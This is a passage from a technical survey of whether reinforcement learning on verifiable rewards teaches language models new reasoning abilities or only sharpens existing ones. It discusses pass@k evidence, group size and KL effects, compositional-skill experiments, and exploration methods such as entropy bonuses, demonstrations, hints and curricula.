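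Some questions will change category by chance. Suppose a question has a success probability of 1 in 8,192 under both models. Each model then has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts. There is therefore a 23 per cent chance that only the trained model solves it, so that it counts as gained, and the same chance that only the base model does, so that it counts as lost. The number of successes would help to separate such cases from real changes. If the base model succeeded 20 times and the trained model never did, chance would be a poor explanation, but a count of gained and lost questions doesn't distinguish 20 successes from one.

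Chance should still produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so a large imbalance suggests a real change. If each of the 223 questions that changed category for ProRL's second version had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split as uneven as 48 to 175 would practically never occur. The splits for Skywork-OR1 and both AceReason models are also hard to attribute to chance. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 16 gains and 23 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The results for OLMo and Open Vision Reasoner are also compatible with no net change.

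In the table, the share of base-model successes that survive training rises with model size, from 93 or 94 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 97 or 98 at 7 billion and 99 at 14 billion. This rise may not be due to size alone, because the models also differ in their training recipes, and the 14-billion models got half as many samples per question and skipped one of the programming benchmarks. Yue and colleagues used more uniform recipes and still found that the 32-billion base model did much better on Minerva than its trained version.

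All these bounds also depend on the decoding settings. Both groups sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, so truncation can exclude responses the model could otherwise produce. Training usually sharpens a model's distribution, so truncation may remove more from the trained model than from the base model. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs had the same entropy as the base model's, which took a temperature of about 0.9 on one benchmark. The trained model then did slightly better at large k but still did worse than the base model, so sharper sampling explains only part of the loss.

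### Supervised training from the same start

Another kind of training on the same model avoids most of the losses, so the base model's own limits cannot fully explain them. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate written solutions, and the other by RL with DAPO. Across six mathematics benchmarks with 1,547 questions in total, the base model solved 1,256 within 256 attempts per question, the SFT model 1,307 and the DAPO model 1,192.

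DAPO often scored higher than SFT on the first attempt, with 85 per cent against 78 on MATH500 and 41 against 36 on Minerva. With 256 attempts on Minerva, it trailed SFT by 55 per cent to 67. It did gain coverage on the two AIME sets, by one question on the 2024 exam and two on the 2025 exam.

The comparison favours SFT in one respect, because the written solutions contain steps that the base model might seldom or never produce, whereas DAPO learned only from the model's own responses and their scores. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well ahead of its base model at every k they plotted.

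### Why pass@k falls

If training had produced the exact tilt of the base policy on each question, no question's pass@k could have fallen, because the tilt raises any success probability that starts between zero and one. (This assumes direct sampling. In special cases, top-p truncation can remove a correct response that it would have kept under the untilted policy.) The losses therefore show that real training departs from the ideal updates covered by the support theorem, so they do not confirm the theorem. The gains are consistent with it, since the base model gives every permitted response some probability.

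Pass@k on a single question depends only on the total probability of a correct response, so it falls only if that total falls, which usually requires some influence from other questions. A common explanation for lower pass@k is that RL shifts probability to the most common correct solutions and away from the rest, but on a single question this shift is not enough. In the example with four answers, the softmax policy gradient drives the probability of B to zero while that of A approaches one, and pass@k rises for every k.

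This can happen when a model has two methods and cannot tell in advance which one a question needs. Suppose method X solves 80 per cent of questions and method Y solves the other 20 per cent. The model starts by using X nine times in ten, so it is right 74 per cent of the time on the first attempt and solves nearly every question within 256 attempts. Training rewards X more often than Y, so the model uses Y less. When it uses Y only once in 10,000 attempts, first-attempt accuracy is 80 per cent, but pass@256 has also fallen to about 80 per cent because the model seldom tries the method that the other questions need. An exact multiplicative update on the choice of method would have this effect even without sampling error, and Y would stay in the support throughout.

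Two experiments suggest that such interference between prompts occurs in practice. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes in which each prompt had exactly one correct sequence of moves, and pass@k still dropped early in training. The model had no alternative solutions to forget, so the loss must have come from some prompts improving at the expense of others. The same group trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and then tested it on instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions. The base model averaged 70.7 per cent at 256 attempts. All the trained versions they report scored lower, and with ordinary GRPO at a group size of eight the figure was 55.9, although first-attempt accuracy had nearly doubled. Since training never sampled these prompts, the change must have come through shared parameters. (The science questions are multiple choice, so part of the loss may again reflect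 less varied guessing.)

Small groups make interference worse for questions that the model rarely solves. If a model has a 0.005 probability of solving a question on each attempt, it has a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but only a 4 per cent chance in a group of eight. The question therefore contributes nothing to the update in nearly all its groups, while other questions keep changing the parameters. This may be why pass@256 fell even on the training questions in the controlled run by Yue and colleagues.

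Group size has a visible effect. Plyusov and colleagues report these averages for Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

The fall and recovery match the paper's analysis of groups that change the policy while missing a rare correct answer. The paper also measures how much training reduced the probability of correct solutions that were improbable under the base model. The drop in probability was smallest for groups of two and largest for groups of eight.

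The model trained with groups of two beat its base at both one attempt and 256, so training can raise accuracy without lowering coverage. This may be partly because such small groups seldom change the policy. With groups of eight, a lower learning rate raised the result at 256 attempts from 64.1 to 69.2 without reducing first-attempt accuracy. Much of the drop in coverage therefore seems to depend on how far training moves the parameters, which is also consistent with coverage falling further in longer runs.

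Even when training spreads a habit across questions, it still matters how concentrated the model's answers to each question become. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and measured the entropy of the final answers. For ProRL, this entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats on average, while accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 per cent. The entropy of individual tokens rose slightly. The trained model was less predictable from word to word but more likely to reach the same final answer each time. On questions it gets wrong, it is therefore more likely to repeat the same mistake.

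*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related loss, in which GRPO suppresses low-probability uses of "wait", "however" and "perhaps", words that often begin a new line of reasoning. Most responses to a hard question fail, so most of the feedback on these words comes from failures, even when the words are useful. Adding a general entropy bonus made performance collapse sooner, because it also raised the probability of irrelevant words. These words occur in answers to all kinds of questions, so suppressing them on some questions could reduce exploration on others.

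The evidence on the KL penalty conflicts. Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a weight of 0.001 and found similar first-attempt accuracy but much lower pass@128 than without it. Plyusov and colleagues tuned the weight for their setup and found that the penalty raised pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1 to 72.0, slightly above the base model. On the tasks outside mathematics, it raised pass@256 from 55.9 to 60.0, which was still more than 10 points below the base model.

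## Can RL teach combinations of skills the base model never produced?

Tests on published models cannot show exactly which skills a base model had before RL, because its pre-training data are enormous and usually secret. Several groups have therefore built artificial tasks that let them control what a model learns before RL. Commonly, they teach the model two skills separately and then reward it for combining them.

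### Two functions taught separately

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels or rotating its letters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what a function does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to predict a function's output without writing code.

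Before RL, Yuan and colleagues gave the model the function definitions and problems that each used one function. They kept its correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and trained the model on these roughly 116,000 examples, so it had to memorise the functions. They then split the functions into two sets, ran RL on problems from one set, and tested on the other. The reward depended only on the final string. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and used no KL penalty.

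RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 per cent, but accuracy on pairs stayed below 25 per cent, and accuracy on longer problems stayed near zero. After RL on pairs, the model solved 64 per cent of pairs of held-out functions. Its accuracy also rose from about 5 to 30 per cent on nests of three functions and from about 1 to 15 per cent on nests of four, although training included no problems that long.

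Yuan and colleagues compared this with a supervised method that repeatedly samples the model's responses to the same pairs and trains it to imitate the correct ones. The supervised method reached only 15 per cent on held-out pairs and never passed 2.6 per cent on nests of three. The support of the base policy cannot explain this gap. If every response had its own separate probability, imitating the correct samples would lead to q conditioned on correctness, which is also the limit of ideal RL as the penalty vanishes. More likely, the two methods change the shared parameters differently, and only RL's changes carry over to new functions. RL also learns from wrong responses and samples afresh after every update. Because the two methods used different learning rates and batch sizes too, the experiment does not isolate the cause.

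The skill partly carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model with basic Countdown training solved about 17 per cent of puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35 per cent. Neither run included Countdown puzzles. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs solved about 6 per cent, while the other two models were near zero. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown training failed completely.

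The model's mistakes also changed. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify responses to nests of three functions. Before RL, more than half of the failures ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread its structure. After RL on pairs of functions, no response ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining failures were errors in applying a single function. The model seems to have learned a general procedure of working through the functions in order and passing each result to the next.

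### Was the combination absent?

Yuan and colleagues withheld pairs from the supervised training, but the model already had a high pass@k on them before RL. The RL-trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, much as it does on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. Sampling 16 responses per prompt would often have produced a correct solution for RL to reward.

Some pairs are also easier than they look because some functions leave many strings unchanged. One removes the last character only if the string has an odd length, and another removes only adjacent duplicates. A response that skips such a function can still be correct and earn the reward.

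The longer problems provide better evidence of a new ability. With five nested functions, the trained model's lead over its base grew from about 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. The base model rarely solved these problems even with that many attempts, and RL training did not include them. The trained model improved on them because training on pairs changed parameters that it also uses for longer problems. An update that treated every prompt separately would not have changed its performance on them.

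This is consistent with the support theorem, but it shows that a rare answer can become common before the model samples it in training, if the model is rewarded for using the same procedure on an easier problem.

### When no complete solution appears

Qu tested what happens when a model knows the parts but almost never combines them. His task uses two operations on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after nine. Each problem requires two to four operations and includes both F and G. A response earned a reward only if every intermediate string and the final one were correct.

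Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then the same 150 GRPO updates. The table shows single-attempt accuracy (%) on 150 held-out problems before and after RL. The post-RL results are averages of three runs.

| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
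| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

After separate training on F and G, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out combination in 64 attempts per problem. RL then failed to improve the two Qwen models. After training on only 100 worked combinations, both solved some problems, and RL raised their accuracy to 45 and 31 per cent.

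Gemma improved without any worked combinations, but it already had rare successes to learn from. Qu checked its responses to the 2,000 training prompts and found that before RL it had solved six of them at least once in 64 attempts each. If each of the six had one success, the success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on held-out problems had about a 64 per cent chance of containing no successes. The held-out test was therefore too small to distinguish a model that could learn from one that could not.

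At a success rate of 1 in 21,000, about one in 1,300 groups of 16 responses would contain a success. Chance may therefore have determined when, or even whether, learning began in each of Gemma's runs, and their results may vary widely around the average of 47.6 per cent.

Eight of the nine model versions with no observed success before RL stayed at zero, and all nine with some success improved. The success rate for complete solutions before RL therefore predicted the outcome well, but skill at the separate operations did not. The versions trained on F and then 300 combinations almost never carried out G correctly on its own, yet they used it correctly inside some complete solutions, and RL made those solutions more common. Qu therefore concedes that he has not shown that measuring the separate skills improves the prediction.

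RL also raised pass@64 in every version that improved, for example from 9 to 55 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B with F and 300 combinations. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, training on some questions often reduced success on others at large k. Qu's problems all require the same short procedure, which may be why progress on one helped with the rest. His models are small and the task is very simple, so the rates at which RL began to work do not carry over directly to larger models.

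### Raising and lowering the base probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed how likely models were to produce an exact line of film dialogue before applying RL. They trained one copy of each model to produce the line more often and another to avoid it, and left a third unchanged. RL then rewarded responses that contained the complete line, with a deduction for extra text. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the line before and after RL, measured from 10,000 samples.

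| Model | Probability raised first | Unchanged | Probability lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 → 99.6 | 3.5 → 99.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 → 98.7 | 0.5 → 10.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 → 92.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0 → 0 |

Qwen3-8B is the largest of the four models. Its unchanged copy never produced the line and learned nothing, while the copy that had been trained on the line beforehand learned it perfectly. Model size therefore cannot explain the failure. The obvious cause is the line's starting probability, although the extra training may have changed other things too.

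The intermediate results may depend on how long training lasted. Qwen2-7B spent about 40 steps on a plateau before it began to improve. If plateau length is inversely proportional to the starting probability, Qwen3-1.7B's plateau would last nearly 300 steps. Its final rate of 10 per cent may therefore reflect when training stopped rather than the most that RL could achieve.

Clay and colleagues also tried dense rewards, which give partial credit. For the film line, the reward rose as the response needed fewer single-character edits to match the target. With this reward, the unchanged Qwen3-1.7B reached 49 per cent and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7 per cent, while Qwen3-8B stayed at zero.

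A similar test used a single problem from AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in about 4 per cent of attempts before RL and 10 per cent after RL that rewarded the final answer. When a second language model gave partial credit for five steps towards the solution, the success rate rose to 92 per cent. The copy that had learned to avoid the correct answer never solved the problem under either reward.

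Clay and colleagues conclude from these results that dense rewards can teach behaviours with "vanishing support in the base model", but their numbers support only the weaker claim that dense rewards can make rare successes more common. The models that improved started with success rates between 0.3 and 4 per cent, and a model that succeeds 4 per cent of the time will solve the problem within 64 attempts about nine times in ten. By Yue and colleagues' standard, this ability was already present. Where 10,000 samples contained no success, partial credit did not help either.

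With partial credit, the copy that had learned to avoid the AIME answer raised its average reward to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues take this as a sign that it was relearning the intermediate steps. But a response earns exactly 0.6 if it completes all five steps but gets the final answer wrong, or if it answers 118 instead of 117, so the model may have settled on a response that earned most of the credit. Since training and testing used the same problem, the experiment also cannot show whether the successful models learned a method that works on other problems.

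### Controlling the pre-training data

All these experiments began with a model that someone else had pre-trained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. They could therefore set both the number of operations in each problem and its subject, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

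In one experiment, pre-training covered problems with two to ten operations. RL improved first-attempt accuracy on these problems but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. The base model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. RL on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both groups, and the largest reported gain was 42 per cent. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations was much less effective because the model rarely earned a reward.

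Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model usually fails at the first attempt but solves within k attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves. As in the string experiment, RL made very rare solutions more common by starting with problems the model could sometimes solve.

Another experiment varied how much of the pre-training data covered a new subject. Pre-training included problems of up to 20 operations in a familiar subject, but only two-operation problems, if any, in the new one. RL then used both subjects equally. When the two-operation problems made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data, the model did not learn to solve harder problems in the new subject. When they made up 1 per cent, it learned to solve problems with as many as 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 per cent. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1 per cent is about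 100 million tokens if the shares are by length.

They also compared RL with mid-training, a stage of further next-token prediction on data close to the RL tasks. Both used problems with 11 to 14 operations, and every mixture used the same total computation. On problems in that range, spending most of the budget on mid-training and a fifth on RL gave the best first-attempt accuracy. On the harder problems, spending most of it on RL worked better, and a mixture beat RL alone by 10.8 per cent. This fits Qu's finding that a little supervised training can supply the first successes that RL needs.

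The stage at which RL starts may also matter. Qu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to unfinished pre-training checkpoints and found large gains in reasoning, even from quite early checkpoints. Direct RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k at larger k, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by RL tended to concentrate the model's answers. If this holds widely, some of the loss of pass@k in published models could come from the training before RL.

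### Do the results conflict?

The experiments reach different conclusions partly because they use different tests of absence. The table compares the main cases.

| Task | Reward during RL | Success on the training problems before RL | What counted as absent | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String functions | correct final string | pairs often solved with repeated attempts | longer problems, rarely solved in about 1,000 attempts | improved on new pairs and longer problems |
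| Digit operations, F and G taught separately | every step correct | at least 1 in 21,000 for Gemma | no success in 9,600 attempts on other problems | Gemma improved, the Qwen models did not |
| Film line, Qwen3-8B | exact line, or closeness to it | none in 10,000 attempts | the same | no improvement |
| Word problems | correct final answer | 11 to 14 operations, some solved in 128 attempts | 15 to 20 operations, almost none solved in 128 attempts | improved on both ranges |

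In all four cases, the result depended much more on whether the training problems produced any successes than on how rare solutions to the test problems were. The thresholds for calling a behaviour absent also differ greatly. At 95 per cent confidence, 128 attempts at a problem without a success rule out only success rates above 2.3 per cent, while 10,000 rule out rates above 0.03 per cent. A behaviour that counts as absent in the word-problem experiment could therefore be common enough for RL to find easily.

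The same explanation may account for a disagreement that *Select and Improve* (2026) describes. Its models learned separate algebraic operations over a finite field, then were trained with RL on chains of three to five such problems. RL helped considerably when the supervised data had included chains of two, but not at all when it had included only single problems. The paper notes that this seems to conflict with the string experiment, in which the supervised data contained no combinations. But Yuan and colleagues began RL with pairs, which their model could already sometimes solve. Chains of three to five may have been too hard for the models trained only on single problems to solve even once.

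Two other results fit the finding that RL on single functions did not teach nesting. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill but rarely solved problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks helps with the separate skills more than training on separate skills helps with combinations. Rewarding single skills does not reinforce combining them.

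RL has improved performance on longer combinations in other settings too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and found gains on puzzles with more numbers and on forms of expression that were new to the model, although some lopsided forms remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent after RL on the original problems. Because the comparison model could already solve some of these chains, the result shows that the model got better at combining skills but doesn't show that it gained a new ability.

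In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) studied models that write small programs from a fixed set of operations. They report that supervised examples taught the models to combine operations, and that RL preserved this ability but did not extend it to greater depth. This is harder to reconcile with the other results, such as the string experiment, where RL on pairs of functions improved performance on problems with up to six. The tasks and supervised data differ, and no experiment has yet shown which difference matters.

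Yuan and Xie object that reports of new abilities depend on restrictive training designs that guide a model towards known kinds of solution. This description is fair, because in each successful case the researchers supplied the component skills and chose training problems that the model could occasionally solve. The gains on longer problems are still real, but they show only that RL can extend a procedure the model sometimes carries out, not that it can invent one the model never carries out.

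### What frontier results can show

Advanced models now produce work that is much harder to dismiss as a repeated benchmark answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A checked proof is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and a proof of a new theorem cannot be a copy of a published one, so the release is evidence of what the complete system can do.

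But a result can be new to mathematicians without being outside the base model's effective support. To learn how often the base model could have produced such a proof, we would need to sample from it on the same problems, with the same tools and a similar amount of computation. Even then, any difference between the base model and the final one might come from supervised training between the two rather than from RL. The number of attempts behind each manuscript also matters, because one proof in 100,000 attempts and one in ten imply very different abilities.

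A modest number of base-model samples can settle whether the model could already prove a theorem only if some of them succeed. Gemma learned from a success rate of about 1 in 21,000, so even 10,000 failures on a theorem would not show that RL had started from a success rate of zero. Calculating the base model's probability of writing a published proof word for word would not help much, because any particular long text is extremely improbable, even under the trained model that produced it. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all correct proofs, and nobody can list them all.

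Qu proposes a test in which researchers give the base model the first part of a verified solution and measure how often it completes the rest, then repeat this with longer and shorter openings. If the base model could finish a proof when given the central lemma but never reached that lemma unaided, the test would identify the lemma as the step that later training had made possible. To credit RL with that step, researchers would also need to run the test on the model from just before RL.

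## Which training changes reach answers the base policy almost never gives?

An answer can stay rare because the learner never samples it, because the objective or the update keeps its probability low, or because success on other prompts does not carry over to it. Exploration bonuses change the objective, demonstrations and hints change where the samples come from, and curricula and explicit states change how much carries over. Only some of these methods bring in solutions from outside, while the rest help the learner find solutions itself.

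### Mixing in an exploration distribution

The most direct way to give D some probability is to add it. Wu and colleagues write such an update as

(1 − γ) · π(y) + γ · e(y),

where π is the reward-weighted policy, e is a separate exploration distribution and γ is its weight. Even if π(y) is zero, the output now has probability γ · e(y).

Suppose e is uniform over the four answers and γ is 0.1. Mixing e into the base policy changes (0.08, 0.02, 0.90, 0) to (0.097, 0.043, 0.835, 0.025). A group of eight responses now contains D about 18 per cent of the time, and multiplicative updates can then raise D's probability further. With the mixture as the reference, a tilt at β = 0.5 raises it to 0.09, while conditioning on correctness instead raises it to 0.15.

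The reference has to change as well as the policy, because a KL penalty towards q would still rule D out. Sampling from the mixture is not enough either, because a multiplicative update would keep the learner's probability of D at zero. A neural language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so for such a model the sampling is what matters.

Uniform exploration fails for long responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it finds a particular 100-token response only about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. Sampling from the model and occasionally substituting a random token works better but still takes many attempts. Suppose the model would choose every token of a correct 100-token response with certainty, except for one that it never chooses. If it picks a random token 1 per cent of the time, the best rate for this case, it writes the correct response about once in 13.5 million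 attempts. If two tokens are missing, even the best rate gives one success in about 45 trillion attempts. An exploration distribution for language therefore has to favour plausible text, and the obvious sources are people and other models.

### Entropy bonuses and rare tokens

An entropy bonus adds α · H(π) to the objective, where H(π) is the policy's entropy and α is a positive weight. If there are N possible outputs and u is the uniform policy over them, then

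H(π) = log N − KL(π||u).

The bonus is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty with u as the reference instead of q. Without any other penalty, the best policy is the exponential tilt of u. In the example with α = 0.5, this policy gives A, B and D a probability of 0.32 each and C a probability of 0.04. If we add a penalty β · KL(π||q) with β above zero, the best policy again gives D zero probability.

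Although the optimum includes D, training may not reach it. With the bonus, an exponentiated-gradient step raises each probability to the power 1 − ηα, then multiplies it by exp(η · r(y)). For a small step size η, this leaves a probability of zero at zero. If D instead starts at one in a million, a step with η = 0.3 and α = 0.5 multiplies its probability by about 9.6. The same step multiplies the probability of an equally rare wrong answer by 7.1, so most of D's increase comes from the bonus rather than from being correct.

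In text, nearly all rare outputs are wrong. The uniform policy over 100-token responses has an entropy of about 1,082 nats, so once α exceeds about 0.0009, the entropy bonus for random text is larger than the reward for a correct answer. Averaging the entropy over tokens would change the scale of α, but the bonus would still push the policy towards random text.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested an entropy bonus on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. Entropy rose out of control early in training, and the share of problems solved within eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary RL. Looser clipping, meant to let rare successes change the policy more, also raised entropy, and the model did not solve noticeably more problems. Rewarding success within k attempts instead of one did not help either, because the model had no successful attempts on most of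 these problems.

Huang and colleagues instead protect selected rare tokens, such as the uses of "wait" and "however" that GRPO suppresses. At each position, their method discards every token less than 2 per cent as probable as the most likely one and rescales the remaining probabilities. A KL penalty stops the policy from driving the surviving tokens' probabilities towards zero. The penalty applies only when the sampled token has survived the filter, is among the least probable 1 per cent or so in the batch, and belongs to a response with a negative advantage.

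With this protection, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.2 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4 after on-policy GRPO and 50.4 with an entropy bonus. For Qwen2.5-32B, the corresponding averages were 52.5, 48.6 and 23.3. The advantage over other exploration methods disappeared when Huang and colleagues reused each batch for several updates.

The filter also limits the method to preserving rare tokens that the model already samples, so it doesn't help with tokens the model almost never samples. If the four answers were single tokens, the cut-off would be 0.018, so B, at 0.02, would just pass, and D, at one in a million, would not. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, performance collapsed.

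### Demonstrations from a stronger model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, take the missing samples from another model. Their method, LUFFY, fills each group of eight with seven responses from the learner and one correct response from DeepSeek-R1. If the learner's seven all fail, the DeepSeek-R1 response still has a positive advantage, so the group provides a training signal it would otherwise lack.

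Seven of every eight training responses now come from the learner and one comes from DeepSeek-R1, so the relevant support is that of the mixture. If the imported response in the example is D, every group the learner trains on contains D.

LUFFY can still be slow to learn D, because it scales the update for each imported token by the learner's own probability of that token, the same factor that slows the softmax policy gradient. A token with probability 0.001 gets about a thousandth of the full update. Yan and colleagues noticed that training reinforced the imported tokens the learner already found likely and neglected the others. They therefore reweight the updates, making those for very rare tokens up to ten times larger, but the update for a one-in-a-million token is still only about a hundred-thousandth of full size. SFT has no such factor. It raises the logarithm of each token's probability,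 so the gradient on the token's score is one minus that probability, which is largest for the rarest tokens.

On a hard set of problems, the training reward for Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero under ordinary RL but kept rising under LUFFY. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1 with LUFFY and 45.5 with ordinary RL. LUFFY also beat SFT that used the same DeepSeek-R1 responses, but that comparison has not held up. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traced the weak SFT results to errors in widely used training software. The most damaging error made the optimiser use only the first part of each batch.

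| Method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average reported by Yan and colleagues | Average measured by Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |

The gap was larger on Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on less mathematics. On five benchmarks, SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7 and LUFFY averaged 14.4. After SFT, the model began RL with a training reward of about 60 per cent. LUFFY did not reach half that level in 500 steps.

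Limozin and colleagues ran their reproduction of LUFFY only once and studied only mathematics and two models. They note that mixing in demonstrations might still help after a proper SFT stage. Their correction changes which method of importing solutions looks best, and if anything strengthens the evidence that importing them works. Neither group measured how many of the newly solved problems the base model could have solved in thousands of attempts.

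### Hints and partial solutions

A hint uses an outside solution without training the model to copy it. The researcher adds the first part of a correct solution to the prompt, the model writes the rest, and RL rewards the completion. No gradient passes through the hint.

Suppose a solution starts with a key lemma that the model writes once in 100,000 attempts, and that after writing the lemma it finishes correctly one time in ten. Unaided, the model solves the problem this way once in a million attempts. If it is given the lemma, a group of eight attempts has a 57 per cent chance of containing at least one success.

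RL can then make the completion almost certain, but in a tabular policy this would raise unaided success only to one in 100,000, because training has not made the model more likely to write the lemma. For the gain to carry over fully to unaided attempts, training on the text after the hint must also change what the model writes before that point, which is possible only with shared parameters.

In one experiment in *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on problems with hints, then tested on the same problems with shorter hints or none. Accuracy rose first with hints slightly shorter than those in training, and eventually with no hint. When training used only very long hints, this transfer was much slower but still measurable after 800 steps.

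The model learned to do more than reproduce the hint. On one problem, about 90 per cent of its hinted responses initially used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of the hints mentioned. During training that share fell, and a different approach that had appeared in under 2 per cent of responses became common, with and without hints.

In another test, the prompt gave the model one problem with its solution and asked it to solve a second. Before training, the model had solved each problem less than 1 per cent of the time within 32 attempts. When both problems needed the same strategy, training raised success within four attempts to 63 per cent on the second problem and 60 per cent on the first, although only solutions to the second were rewarded. Ordinary RL on the second problem alone reached 18 per cent. Pairing unrelated problems gave no such benefit. These case studies cover only a few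 problems, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

For their main experiment, Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems on which a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed 512 times. They kept sampling from the same model until they had one correct solution to each problem, then took three excerpts from each solution as hints, each containing between 40 and 80 per cent of it. Training on the problems both with and without hints raised accuracy without hints on those problems to 45 points above the best alternative, SFT on the same solutions followed by RL. It also needed about half the computation, including that used to find the solutions. On AIME 2025, the lead was 18 points at eight attempts and 28 at 64, whereas in most earlier tests of RLVR it shrank as the number of attempts grew.

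Their theory counts the attempts needed to find a solution separately from the updates needed to learn it. If finding one takes R attempts, the policy that produces it has a KL divergence from the base policy of order log R, and their bound on the number of updates grows only in proportion to that divergence. The learner therefore has to make the R attempts only once, during the search. They also prove that, in the worst case, hints can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. The learner starts with the longest hint, learns the last step and works backwards. The reduction is similar to that from a reward after every token, but this method needs a reward only for the finished answer. It does require a correct solution in advance.

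*POPE* used the openings of human solutions as hints. For each problem, Qu and colleagues chose the shortest opening with which the model succeeded at least once, and they trained on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. The model solved 10 per cent more of the hard problems within 16 attempts. On competition benchmarks, it solved up to 58 per cent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 48 per cent for the base model.

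Qu and colleagues also found that changing the instruction could weaken the transfer. Their usual instruction told the model to study the partial solution and continue from it, and the model often went back over the earlier steps. When a modified instruction forbade the model to restate or refer to those steps, success with hints rose but success without them fell. Their explanation is that when a model retraces a hint in its own words, it passes through states that it might also reach unaided, and so learns what to do from there. Success with a hint is therefore weak evidence of unaided ability, which has to be tested separately.

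Both groups found that SFT on their solutions harmed later exploration, which seems to conflict with the success of SFT followed by RL in the comparison with LUFFY. The amount and kind of data may explain the difference. Limozin and colleagues used about 46,000 long reasoning traces, whereas Setlur and colleagues had 1,000 and say that SFT would need a much larger set to avoid the problem. Human solutions are also written differently from a model's own reasoning, so copying them disturbs the model more.

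### Curricula

A curriculum is meant to make a rare solution more common before training on it directly. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, but solves a ten-step problem of the same kind about once in a thousand. During training, the model can learn from its successes on the shorter problem. If this raises the reliability of each step to 95 per cent, the model will solve the 20-step problem 36 per cent of the time, although it has never trained on it. The string-function and word-problem experiments relied on this effect.

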